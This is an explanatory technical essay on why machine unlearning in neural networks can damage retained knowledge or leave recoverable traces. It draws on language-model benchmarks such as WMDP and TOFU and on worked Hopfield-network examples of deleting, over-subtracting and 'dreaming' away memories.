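# Why unlearning a capability may damage others or leave traces behind

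## What it means to remove a capability, and how success is judged

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it loses some particular knowledge or skill and keeps the rest. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and most of the early research to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a company that has already trained a model on those data cannot simply remove them from it. With large language models, developers now also want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

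Removing a harmful capability may also remove useful knowledge, or it may leave enough in the network for the harmful knowledge to return with little effort. Both problems arise from how a network stores what it has learned.

### Weights, loss and shared storage

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those steps. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

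Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a question with a known answer, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token of the answer, and averages over the tokens. The result is zero if the model is certain of every correct token, and it grows without limit as those probabilities approach zero. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of text, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a model that already works, usually with far less data. Many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss.

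This procedure does not reserve particular weights for particular facts. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) starts with the simplest alternative, a local representation, in which each thing the network knows about has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, as *Multilayer Perceptrons* (Marcus, 2003) defines it, a set of simultaneously active nodes encodes each input, and each of those nodes can also help encode other inputs. The weights that connect the nodes therefore serve many inputs, so a training step on a sentence about smallpox moves weights that also matter for sentences about influenza or vaccines.

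A clerk can delete one record from a database without changing the others, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model's parameters contain no such record to find and delete.

### What goes and what stays

The forget set is the data, facts or skill that the model is meant to lose. The retain set is data that the developer uses as a sample of what the model should keep. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) divides the retain set into adjacent knowledge, from the same field as the forget set, and generic text from elsewhere. If the forget set consists of papers on making viruses more transmissible, the virology that a medical student needs is adjacent, and a Wikipedia article about a railway is generic. The division matters because a removal can change adjacent knowledge as much as its target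 while barely changing the model's performance on generic text, so a test that uses only generic text would record the removal as a success.

The most direct method is gradient ascent, which reverses training to raise the loss on the forget set. Since the loss has no upper limit, the procedure has no built-in stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that even when a small classifier gives the correct label a probability near zero, each further step changes its weights about as much as before. In language models, these continued changes eventually lead to gibberish on every subject, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

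Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), replaces the loss with one that has a floor. Write p for the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer and p₀ for the probability that the original model gave. NPO minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive setting that the developer chooses. As p falls towards zero the expression does too, and the push on the weights fades once the model has stopped giving the answer. As β shrinks towards zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Developers commonly add a term for ordinary training on the retain set to either method.

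Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works further inside the network, on the activations, which are the numbers a layer produces while the model reads a text. It picks a random direction at the start, then fine-tunes the model to move its activations on forget-set text towards one point in that direction while keeping its activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) explains that this blocks answers because, if all the forget-set text arrives at the same point, the later layers receive the same input whatever the question was and cannot tell one fact from another.

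*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and also describes a variant called CUT. CUT replaces RMU's random direction with one taken from the difference between the model's internal states on two prompts, one calling it a novice in a subject and the other calling it an expert. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, which would best have protected the adjacent knowledge. But CUT did better with general Wikipedia text, because material too close to the forget set taught the model the removed knowledge again.

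### Benchmarks with different targets

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge, and they count 4,157 four-choice questions in it. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives smaller numbers, about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Because publishing dangerous questions would be a risk, Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. To check the proxy, they withheld 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is weaker evidence that it has that knowledge, since a model may know the pieces and be unable to put them together.

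To test whether a model keeps its general knowledge, most researchers use MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its score on the virology questions within MMLU fell sharply, so an average over many subjects can hide a large loss in one of them.

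TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, sacrifices realism for control. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned models on the full set. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. No real text mentions them, so the experimenters know that the model learned about them from the fine-tuning data. They can also fine-tune a second model on only the remaining authors. This retrained reference shows how a model behaves when the removal is complete.

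Maini and colleagues compare the two models by computing the ratio of the probability each assigns to a set of false answers to the probability it assigns to a true one, then testing whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. A p-value below 0.05 means that the models are distinguishable by this test. None of their four baseline methods, including gradient ascent, scored above 0.05, even with the smallest forget set. NPO did much better a few months later, and Zhang and colleagues report the first reasonable results for forgetting half or more of the authors.

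On the TOFU benchmark, the target is to match the behavior of the retrained model. On WMDP, Shkabrii and colleagues instead set the target at 25%, the score of a model that guesses at random.

### Removing examples and removing a capability

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" has been used for two separate problems. The first is removing the influence of particular training examples, which they call "untraining". It should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained on everything except those examples. The second is removing a capability, which they would still call "unlearning". It starts from a few examples of a behaviour and should produce a model that matches one trained without any examples of that behaviour, including those the developer never listed.

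They illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set holds two circles and a star, and the remaining data contain plenty of other circles but few stars. A model retrained without the three shapes still recognises the two circles, because it learned what a circle is from the others, but it fails on the star. Perfect untraining therefore preserves the model's ability to recognise circles. Removing that capability requires changing the model much more.

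The effect of untraining on the rest of the model's behaviour depends on what the removed examples contributed. If the model would have predicted them correctly anyway, and they taught it nothing about other cases, untraining changes nothing. If the model had only memorised them, it loses just its correct predictions on those examples. But some examples also support the model's predictions on others, and removing their influence correctly makes those predictions worse too.

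Triantafillou and colleagues admit that the capability version needs a definite body of training data that gave rise to the behaviour. For a skill as general as detecting edges in images, no such body exists, and developers who start from a large pretrained model seldom know which of its training texts taught it what. A reference model retrained without the relevant data is therefore mostly hypothetical for dangerous virology, which helps to explain why WMDP uses the accuracy of random guessing as its standard instead. For a related reason, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, judge privacy the most workable use of unlearning. A deletion request names specific data, whereas controlling a capability involves knowledge that has both good and bad uses.

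Removing examples from the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing similar outputs. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, because models generalise. A developer who cares only about outputs may settle for suppression, which stops the model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold. Output filters and training the model to refuse are both forms of suppression.

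### When losing a skill is the correct result

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", defines unlearning solely as making a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues would rename this task "untraining", while most of the literature uses "unlearning" both for this task and for the one they distinguish from it. *Position* concludes from its definition that if the forget set helped to build a skill that reaches beyond its own examples, and the retrained model would lack that skill, then the unlearned model must lose it too.

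Their main example is a model trained without permission on worked mathematical solutions from another company's system. The owner of that system demands that the data's influence be removed. It would be easy to make the model fail on the problems in that dataset. But if it still solves other kinds of hard problems that a model trained without the solutions could not, the data still affect it. A developer would report the loss of general mathematical ability as damage, but here it is what the owner asked for.

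Yoon and colleagues consider several objections to using retraining as the test of unlearning. One is that retraining a frontier model costs too much to do routinely. They reply that a researcher can name the best available proxy or make a weaker claim. Another is that a retrained model may invent answers where it lacks evidence, or give the "forgotten" answer because other documents contained it. They accept both, and argue that a developer who wants the model to say nothing in such cases is asking for a policy on outputs.

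The argument is convincing for deletion requests, because it defines what a request requires without depending on anyone's preferences. It fits hazardous knowledge less well. A developer who wants a model that cannot help with weapons but can still help a vaccine laboratory does not care which papers taught it ordinary virology. Yoon and colleagues accept that a method for preserving such a skill may be very useful, but deny that it is unlearning.

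Suppose a model scores 80% on ordinary virology. A model retrained without the weapons papers would score 70%, because those papers also taught some ordinary virology. After the removal, the original model scores 75%. For a developer who wanted to keep ordinary virology, this is a loss of five points. Judged against the retrained model, however, the removal is incomplete because the score is still five points too high.

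Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or skill that the developer meant to keep, and its size depends on the developer's aim. If the aim is to delete data, only a shortfall against the retrained reference counts as damage. If the aim is to remove one capability and leave the others intact, the baseline is the original model, so the whole drop from 80% to 75% is damage.

A trace is anything left in the model that makes the removed knowledge easier to recover than it would be in a model that never had it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes an ideal in which the unwanted behaviour does not return even after a small amount of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on the right texts will also teach the knowledge to a model that never had it, so relearning is evidence of a trace only if it happens faster or from less data than it would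 in such a model. An answer that the model can infer from knowledge it should keep is not evidence of a trace either, because a model that never saw the forget set could infer it too.

Retraining from scratch without the forget set leaves no trace of it, because the new weights were never trained on it, although the model may lose some related skills. Unlearning methods start from the old weights, which store the knowledge to be removed together with the knowledge to be kept. The question is when this shared storage forces a removal to damage other capabilities or leave a trace, and when a better method could avoid both.

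## Deleting one memory from a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network stores all its memories in one shared set of weights, yet it is possible to delete any one of them exactly, without harming the others or leaving a trace. Shared storage therefore does not by itself make damage or traces unavoidable. Exact deletion depends on the rule that sets the weights, an accurate copy of the memory, and subtracting the right amount from the weights. Changing any of these can harm other memories, leave a trace of the deleted one, or both.

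### Storage and recall

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. In his example, the input "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the full citation of a paper by Kramers and Wannier.

The network has N neurons, each with a connection to every other. Hopfield's neurons took the values 0 and 1, but most later work uses −1 and +1, which makes the algebra simpler. A memory, or pattern, is a list of N such values, one for each neuron. To store patterns A, B, C and so on, the Hebbian rule sets the weight between neurons i and j to

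Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) · (AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ + CᵢCⱼ + …),

and leaves out connections from a neuron to itself. Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight if the two neurons have the same value in it, and subtracts 1/N if they have opposite values.

Recall starts by setting the neurons to a cue, such as a damaged copy of A. The neurons then update one at a time. The input to neuron i, hᵢ, is found by multiplying the current value sⱼ of every other neuron j by the weight Jᵢⱼ and adding up the results. The neuron becomes +1 if its input is positive and −1 if it is negative. This continues until no neuron changes.

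Hopfield proved that the process must stop by defining an energy for every state of the network: E = −½ · Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all pairs of different neurons in both orders. Flipping neuron i changes the energy by 2sᵢhᵢ, which is negative whenever the neuron's value disagrees with the sign of its input hᵢ, so every flip the process makes lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually reach one where no single flip would lower the energy further. The proof holds only if the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i and the neurons change one at a time.

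The overlap between the current state and pattern A, written m(A), is the average of Aᵢsᵢ over all neurons. It is 1 if the two are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With Hebbian weights the energy is, apart from a constant,

E = −(N/2) · (m(A)² + m(B)² + m(C)² + …),

so each pattern contributes one term of its own, which lowers the energy of states that resemble it. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, illustrates this with 18 random patterns in a network of 400 neurons. Starting from one of the patterns with 28% of its values flipped, the network restored it completely.

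### Crosstalk and the limit on load

The input to a neuron splits up in the same way as the energy. Ignoring self-connections,

hᵢ = Aᵢ·m(A) + Bᵢ·m(B) + Cᵢ·m(C) + …

When the network is in state A, m(A) is 1, and the first term is a signal of size 1 that holds neuron i at its correct value. The remaining terms are crosstalk, the disturbance from the other patterns stored in the same weights. If the patterns are random and independent, each other pattern's overlap with A is an average of N random signs, with mean zero and variance 1/N. With P patterns there are P − 1 such terms, so the crosstalk has variance (P − 1)/N. This is almost exactly the load, α = P/N, which is the number of patterns per neuron.

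A neuron flips from its correct value when the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1. If the crosstalk follows a normal distribution with standard deviation √α, where α is the load, about 8 neurons in 10,000 flip at a load of 0.1 and about 36 in 10,000 at a load of 0.138. This suggests that recall should get worse gradually as patterns accumulate.

In fact it fails abruptly. In Hopfield's simulations of 100 neurons, the network almost always recalled 5 patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half led to stable states with fewer than five wrong neurons, and the rest led to states quite unlike the pattern. The simple estimate doesn't capture this because it covers only the moment before any neuron has flipped. Crosstalk from the weights flips the first few neurons, and the same weights then carry the wrong values to all the others, which adds to the noise and causes more errors.

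Dehghani gives three equations for a very large network with this feedback, and they combine into one. Let y be the signal divided by √2 times the standard deviation of the noise, feedback included. A stable state near the pattern exists only if some positive y satisfies

√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) · e^(−y²).

Here erf is the error function from statistics, and erf(y) is the overlap between the recalled state and the pattern. The right-hand side peaks at about 0.525, near y = 1.51, and the left-hand side passes that value at a load of 0.138. Just below that load, the network still recalls about 98.4% of a pattern's values correctly, although feedback has raised the variance of the noise to about 1.5 times the load. Just above it, the equation has no solution, and no stable state remains near the pattern. Since this is true of every stored pattern, the network loses all of them together. Zenke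 and Laborieux (2024) call this the "blackout catastrophe" in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky found this limit in the 1980s using methods from statistical physics, but did not prove it mathematically. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026) lists later refinements that move the figure only to about 0.1382, and lower bounds that have risen from 0.056 to 0.08. The limit allows a few errors in each recalled pattern. If every value must be right, a network of N neurons can hold only about N/(2 ln N) patterns, which is 72 for 1,000 neurons instead of 138.

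In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner asked how many random patterns such a network could hold with the best possible weights. For a pattern to be stable, the input to every neuron must have the right sign. That sign depends only on the weights leading into the neuron, so the problem can be solved one neuron at a time. Each additional pattern rules out some choices of those weights, and Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Neural networks* (2023) that no choices remain at a load of 2. So 1,000 neurons could hold up to 2,000 patterns, more than fourteen times the Hebbian limit. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Gardner's condition requires only that each pattern be stable, not that the network can recover it from a damaged cue. Still, the collapse at 0.138 is clearly a property of the Hebbian rule, since a network with the same number of connections can hold far more patterns with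 other weights.

### Subtracting one pattern

The Hebbian rule stores each pattern without regard to the others, which is a weakness but also makes deletion easy. Subtracting AᵢAⱼ/N from every weight Jᵢⱼ deletes A and leaves (1/N) · (BᵢBⱼ + CᵢCⱼ + …), exactly the weights the rule would have produced if A had never been stored.

The network after deletion and the retrained reference therefore have the same weights, so no test can distinguish them, and relearning A takes the same amount of training in both. Deletion also makes the retained patterns easier to recall, because the variance of the crosstalk falls by 1/N for each deleted pattern. In a large network just above the critical load, deleting a few patterns can make all the others recoverable again. Hopfield noted that adding memories beyond the limit makes all of them irretrievable unless the network has some way to forget old ones,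 and Zenke and Laborieux describe dropping the earliest terms from the sum as one remedy.

*The Decimation Scheme for Symmetric Matrix Factorization* (Camilli and Mézard, 2023) uses the same subtraction to find out which patterns a noisy matrix of Hebbian weights contains. The method lets the network settle into one pattern, subtracts that pattern's term, and repeats the search with one fewer pattern and less crosstalk. Deletion therefore does not require a saved copy of the original pattern, because the network can supply one, though perhaps with some errors.

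Physicists who study Hopfield networks usually use "unlearning" to mean weakening spurious states, which are stable states that nobody taught the network, rather than removing a chosen memory. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) builds on a 1983 procedure with this aim.

### Two patterns that overlap

A forget set overlaps with the knowledge adjacent to it, whereas random patterns have almost no overlap. Suppose a network stores just two patterns, A, which is to be deleted, and its neighbour B, which is to be kept. They agree at 80% of the neurons and differ at 20%, so their overlap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

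The support for B at neuron i is Bᵢhᵢ. The neuron keeps B's value if the support is positive and flips if it is negative. When the network is in state B, B's term contributes 1 to the support at every neuron, while A's term contributes +0.6 where the two patterns agree and −0.6 where they differ. The support is therefore 1.6 at 80% of the neurons and 0.4 at the rest. Hopfield saw the effect of this weak support when he stored two patterns that differed at 20 of 100 neurons, along with six more random patterns. The two similar patterns usually still had separate stable states, but those states had shifted. When the patterns differed at only 10 neurons, the two states often merged.

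After A is subtracted, the support for B is 1 at every neuron. It fell where the patterns agreed, because A was reinforcing B there, and rose where they differed. The rise matters more because the neurons with the least support are the most likely to flip. If crosstalk from other patterns has variance 0.05, deleting A reduces the share of B's neurons that would flip at the first step from about 0.7% to about 4 in a million.

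If someone now presents A as a cue, the input to every neuron is 0.6 times its value in B, so the network settles into B. B matches 80% of A's values, whereas an unrelated pattern would match 50%. An evaluator who counted matching values might conclude that the deletion had failed, although a network that had never stored A would also return B.

Preventing this answer would require making the network worse at recalling B. The deleted pattern is identical to a copy of B with 20% of its values flipped, and the network's purpose is to repair such copies. It cannot treat the same state as a forbidden memory in one case and a damaged cue in the other.

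### Subtracting too much or too little

Subtracting c times A's term, rather than the term itself, changes the support for B to 1.6 − 0.6c where the patterns agree and 0.4 + 0.6c where they differ.

| Multiple of A's term subtracted | Support for B where A and B agree (80% of neurons) | Support for B where they differ (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

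The support at the shared neurons reaches zero when c is about 2.67, and beyond that B is no longer stable. For any positive overlap m, the threshold is 1 + 1/m, so a pattern with an overlap of 0.1 would remain stable until c reached 11. Excessive deletion first harms the patterns closest to the target, in the features they share with it. A test on distant patterns would miss this damage, just as a test on generic text can miss a loss of ordinary virology knowledge.

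Subtracting too much also leaves a trace. With c = 2, the weights contain B's term minus A's term, so they push the network's state away from A, an effect that would be absent if the network had never stored A. Reversing the sign of every weight makes A's term positive again. The support for A is then 0.4 where the two patterns agree and 1.6 where they differ, so A is stable. Anyone with access to the weights can therefore recover it.

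Subtracting too little is harder to notice. If c = 0.5, the support for A is −0.1 at the neurons where it differs from B, so the network settles into B when cued with A, just as it would after a complete deletion. But half of A's term is still in the weights. For A to become stable again, its term must exceed 0.6 of its original strength. The half-deleted network is 0.1 short of that, while a network that never stored A is 0.6 short, so relearning A requires only a sixth as much change in the half-deleted network.

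### Subtracting an imperfect copy

The copy of the pattern may also contain errors. Suppose no other pattern interferes with A, and the copy has an overlap of 0.9 with A, so that 5% of its values are wrong. After the copy is subtracted, the support for A is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 at the 95% of neurons where the copy is right and 1.9 at the rest, so A is still stable, but only weakly. Even at a load of 0.01, the typical crosstalk is as large as 0.1, and about a sixth of the neurons with support 0.1 would flip at the first step. If the neighbour B is still in the network, A is unstable, because the support for A is 1 − 0.9 − 0.6 = −0.5 at neurons where A and B differ and the copy is right.

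Subtracting the faulty copy of A leaves a remnant of A and also damages B slightly. If the errors in the copy are unrelated to B, the copy has an overlap of 0.54 with B. At most neurons the subtraction still works roughly as intended, leaving B's support between 0.94 and 1.06. But at the 1% of neurons where A differs from B and the copy of A is wrong, the support for B falls from 0.4 to 1 − 0.6 − 0.54 = −0.14, and those neurons flip.

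Camilli and Mézard count these errors as a separate source of noise, because each imperfect subtraction leaves a remainder that disturbs later steps. At loads where they can recover a first pattern, the copies are accurate enough that subtracting them reduces crosstalk more than it adds noise.

Even a perfect copy of a pattern may not be enough to delete it if the weights no longer equal the sum of every stored pattern's contributions. Hopfield considered a network that makes room for new memories by limiting each weight to whole numbers between −3 and 3. If a weight is already 3, a pattern that would add 1 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting that pattern's contribution would then lower the weight to 2, although it would still be 3 in a network that had never seen the pattern.

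### Rules that fit all the patterns together

To store more patterns than the Hebbian rule allows, a learning rule must account for their overlaps. The pseudo-inverse rule does this by choosing weights that reproduce every stored pattern exactly and give zero for any input unrelated to all of them. It removes the crosstalk between patterns as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) describes the rule's weights as a sum that pairs each pattern with a second vector, which measures how much of that pattern is in the current state. This second vector equals the pattern itself only if no two patterns overlap; otherwise it depends on all the stored patterns.

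In the example with A and B, the pseudo-inverse rule gives B a support of 1 at every neuron even while A is stored. Subtracting A's Hebbian term then lowers B's support to 0.4 at the 80% of neurons where the patterns agree. The same subtraction was harmless in the Hebbian network, but it damages B here because the pseudo-inverse rule had already corrected for the overlap and the subtraction corrects for it again.

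A can still be deleted exactly by removing only the part of it that is not already present in B. That part is proportional to A − 0.6B. With more patterns, exact deletion removes the part of A that no weighted sum of the retained patterns can reproduce. Computing this requires the complete retain set as well as the forget set, whereas deletion in the Hebbian network requires only the forget set.

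Error-correcting rules create another dependence between patterns. *Implicit Bias and Invariance* (2025) describes the perceptron rule, which changes a neuron's weights according to the difference between its desired and actual response. If the weights learned from earlier patterns already produce the right response to a new one, the rule leaves them unchanged. The changes made while teaching A therefore depend on the patterns taught before it, and later changes depend on A. Subtracting the changes made while teaching A would not undo the later ones.

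Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, study a similar contrast in a simple model of how language models recall facts. A single weight matrix must link each of p inputs, such as cities, to its own output, such as a country, by giving that output a higher score than any other. Inputs and outputs are random vectors with d entries. The Hebbian solution is again a sum with one term per fact, so deleting a fact means subtracting its term. The best possible matrix can store facts until p · log p reaches about d²/2. The scores of correct answers vary widely under the Hebbian rule, whereas the best matrix raises each one just above the scores of competing outputs. Many facts in the best matrix therefore have only a small margin, and a deletion that slightly lowers their scores could let a wrong answer score higher.

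### Memories in a list

The difficulty comes from merging the patterns into one set of numbers, so a network that keeps them apart avoids it. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the squared overlap in the energy with a function that rises more steeply. The energy is still a sum with one term per pattern, so deleting a memory means removing its term. But a close match now counts for much more than many weak ones, and Pham (2026) notes in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that the memories interfere with each other much less than in the classical network.

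In the modern continuous Hopfield network, the memories are vectors of ordinary numbers, and the network stores each one as a separate entry in a list. To update its state, it compares the state x with every memory and computes a weighted average of the list. The weight of memory A is

exp(β · A·x) / (exp(β · A·x) + exp(β · B·x) + …),

where A·x measures the similarity between A and x, and β controls how strongly the network favours the closest match. Deleting A means striking it off the list. The entries for the other memories do not change, and the result is identical to a network that never held A.

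Suppose A and B have length 1 and an overlap of 0.6, and β is 10. A cue of A gives A about 98% of the weight and B about 2%. Once A is deleted, the same cue gives B all of the weight, so the network recalls B, just as the Hebbian network did. This clean deletion requires storage that grows with every memory, as Dehghani points out, while the classical network has a fixed number of weights.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, attach such a list to an ordinary neural network, which might estimate age groups from faces. Each entry summarises one person in the training data, and the system deletes it when that person asks to be forgotten. But the main network was trained on the same person's pictures, and its weights may still hold information about them. Fan and colleagues therefore train the system further after each deletion,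 using one picture of that person and the retained data. They report that this is up to 54.8 times faster than retraining, but they do not claim that it removes all of that information.

### What does not carry over to language models

A language model's weights are also the sum of their starting values and all the small changes made in training. But each change depends on the weights at the time, and therefore on everything the model had learned before. If a developer subtracted the changes that came from the forget set, the later changes would still be those computed for a model that had trained on it. And the forget set is at best an imperfect representation of the knowledge to be removed.

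The 0.138 figure does not directly apply to such a model either, since it holds for random patterns under the Hebbian rule. Zenke and Laborieux also warn against confusing two kinds of "catastrophic forgetting". In a Hopfield network, the term refers to the loss of all memories when too many are stored, which can be prevented by overwriting old ones. In networks trained by gradient descent, it refers to the overwriting itself.

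Language models contain something close to a modern Hopfield network. Their attention layers, which let the model use earlier tokens in a text, compute a weighted average of the same form. Dehghani shows that the two calculations are identical if the same vectors are used for comparison and averaging. In most language models these vectors differ, and the model passes its input once through a series of different layers instead of repeating one update until it settles. The more important difference for deletion is that the list in an attention layer holds the text the model is currently reading. Removing a document from the prompt and rerunning the model removes all of that document's entries, but what the model learned about the subject in training remains in its weights.

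## Spurious states: what a network stores without being taught

Patterns that share weights can combine into spurious states, which nobody taught the network. Some of these states closely resemble a deleted pattern that barely contributed to them. An evaluator who sees the resemblance may conclude that the deletion failed. A developer who tries to remove the spurious state may damage many other memories.

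### "Walter, grey"

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, gave an example with three memories in 16 neurons.

| | Neurons 1–8 | Neurons 9–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | + + + + − − − − | + + − + − + − − |
| Memory 2 | + + + + − − − − | − − + − + − + + |
| Memory 3 | + + − − + + − − | + − − + + − − + |
| Spurious state | + + + + − − − − | + − − + + − − + |

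The spurious state is a mixture in which each neuron takes the value it has in most of the three memories. In the first half, memories 1 and 2 agree, so the state takes their value even where memory 3 differs. In the second half, memories 1 and 2 are opposites, so the state matches memory 3. Hopfield and colleagues compared this to learning "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", and then recalling "Walter, grey" because grey resembles black and white equally.

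No two of these memories overlap, but the mixture has an overlap of 0.5 with each. If we ignore self-connections, the mixture's support is 1.5 at the four neurons where all three memories agree and 0.5 at the other twelve. Both values are positive, so no neuron flips. A stored memory has a support of 1 everywhere, and its energy valley is a third deeper than the mixture's.

Two patterns cannot form a mixture this way, because their sum is zero at about half the neurons and nothing keeps those neurons in a fixed state. More generally, according to *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013), equal mixtures in the standard Hopfield network can be stable only if they combine an odd number of patterns. A mixture can include each pattern as it is, include it with every sign reversed, or leave it out. The number of mixtures therefore grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of patterns (*Bistable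 Gradient Networks in the Thermodynamic Limit*), so ten patterns would give tens of thousands.

Some memory networks can avoid mixtures. *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025) studies a network in which each neuron holds a vector instead of a single sign. Simulations that began in a mixture of three patterns always ended in one of the three.

Deleting a pattern exactly also removes its mixtures. In the example, subtracting memory 3 reduces the support for "Walter, grey" to zero throughout the second half, where memories 1 and 2 cancel. Subtracting only half of memory 3's term leaves a support of 0.25 there, and the mixture remains.

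### Unlearning without a target

Hopfield and colleagues proposed a way to weaken spurious states without knowing what they are. The procedure starts the network in a random state and lets it settle. It then subtracts a small fraction of the Hebbian term for the state it reached, and repeats. In their simulation, each round removed 1% of what storing that state would have added.

In one experiment, researchers stored five memories in a network of 32 neurons and counted how many random starting states led to each. At first, the easiest memory to reach attracted about three times as many starts as the hardest. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and also reduced the share of starts that ended in spurious states. The network settles more often into states that attract many starts, so the procedure weakens those states more.

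In the sixteen-neuron example, unlearning destabilizes a mixture sooner than a memory because the mixture's weakest support is lower. Each round that ends in a state lowers that state's support by 0.01 at every neuron. Fifty rounds ending in the mixture reduce its weakest support from 0.5 to zero, while a memory would need a hundred rounds ending in it. After the mixture's fifty rounds, each of the three memories still has a support of at least 0.75.

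The aim of this kind of "unlearning" is to keep all five memories and recall them more reliably, and nobody chooses what to remove. The procedure also subtracts a real memory whenever the network settles into one, and Hopfield and colleagues warned that too much unlearning would eventually destroy all the memories.

In the same issue of *Nature*, Crick and Mitchison's *The function of dream sleep* (1983) proposed that rapid-eye-movement sleep removes unwanted modes of activity from the cortex through "reverse learning", which weakens the connections that normal learning would strengthen. They summarised the idea as "We dream in order to forget." Hopfield and colleagues worked independently and did not set out to model sleep, but researchers now often call their procedure "dreaming". A later revision of the hypothesis, *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks*, argues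 that the brain's problem is memories imprinted too strongly, such as obsessive ones, rather than mixtures. Weakening these strong memories would be closer to removing a chosen item.

### Why dreaming works, and when to stop

An eigenvector of the weights is a pattern of activity that the weights only rescale, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the earlier example, where patterns A and B have an overlap of 0.6, the part they share has an eigenvalue of 1.6 and the part that distinguishes them has an eigenvalue of 0.4. These values are also the support for B where the patterns agree (1.6) and where they differ (0.4).

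Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues (2023), in *Eigenvector dreaming*, found that the 1983 procedure mainly lowers the largest eigenvalues until they form a plateau. This weakens the features many patterns share, which cause crosstalk. At loads below about 0.59, every memory becomes perfectly stable after enough dreams, but further dreaming makes some unstable again. Recall from damaged cues was best when dreaming stopped as soon as every memory was stable.

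In *Dreaming neural networks*, Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018) designed a variant that also reinforces the stored patterns. They proved that its weights converge, with high probability, to those of the pseudo-inverse rule, which removes crosstalk entirely. This variant reaches a load of 1, the maximum when connections are equally strong in both directions. Without that restriction, the maximum is Gardner's limit of 2. In *Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming*, Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2023) showed that ordinary training with a penalty on large weights gives essentially the same result, and that a weaker penalty corresponds to more dreaming.

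In this variant, a dreaming time of t changes each Hebbian eigenvalue x to

x(1 + t) / (1 + tx).

The rule makes A and B easier to tell apart, but it also spoils the simple method of deletion. If A had never been stored, the support for B would be 1 everywhere at any dreaming time. The last column shows the result of subtracting A's Hebbian term after dreaming.

| Dreaming time | Support for B while A is stored (where they agree / differ) | Support for B after subtracting A's Hebbian term (agree / differ) |
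|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 / 0.40 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.23 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 1.17 |
| 9 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.44 / 1.47 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 1.60 |

The last row is the pseudo-inverse case, and the damage to B grows towards the value in that row as dreaming continues. The better a network separates its memories, the more this kind of deletion damages the target's neighbours.

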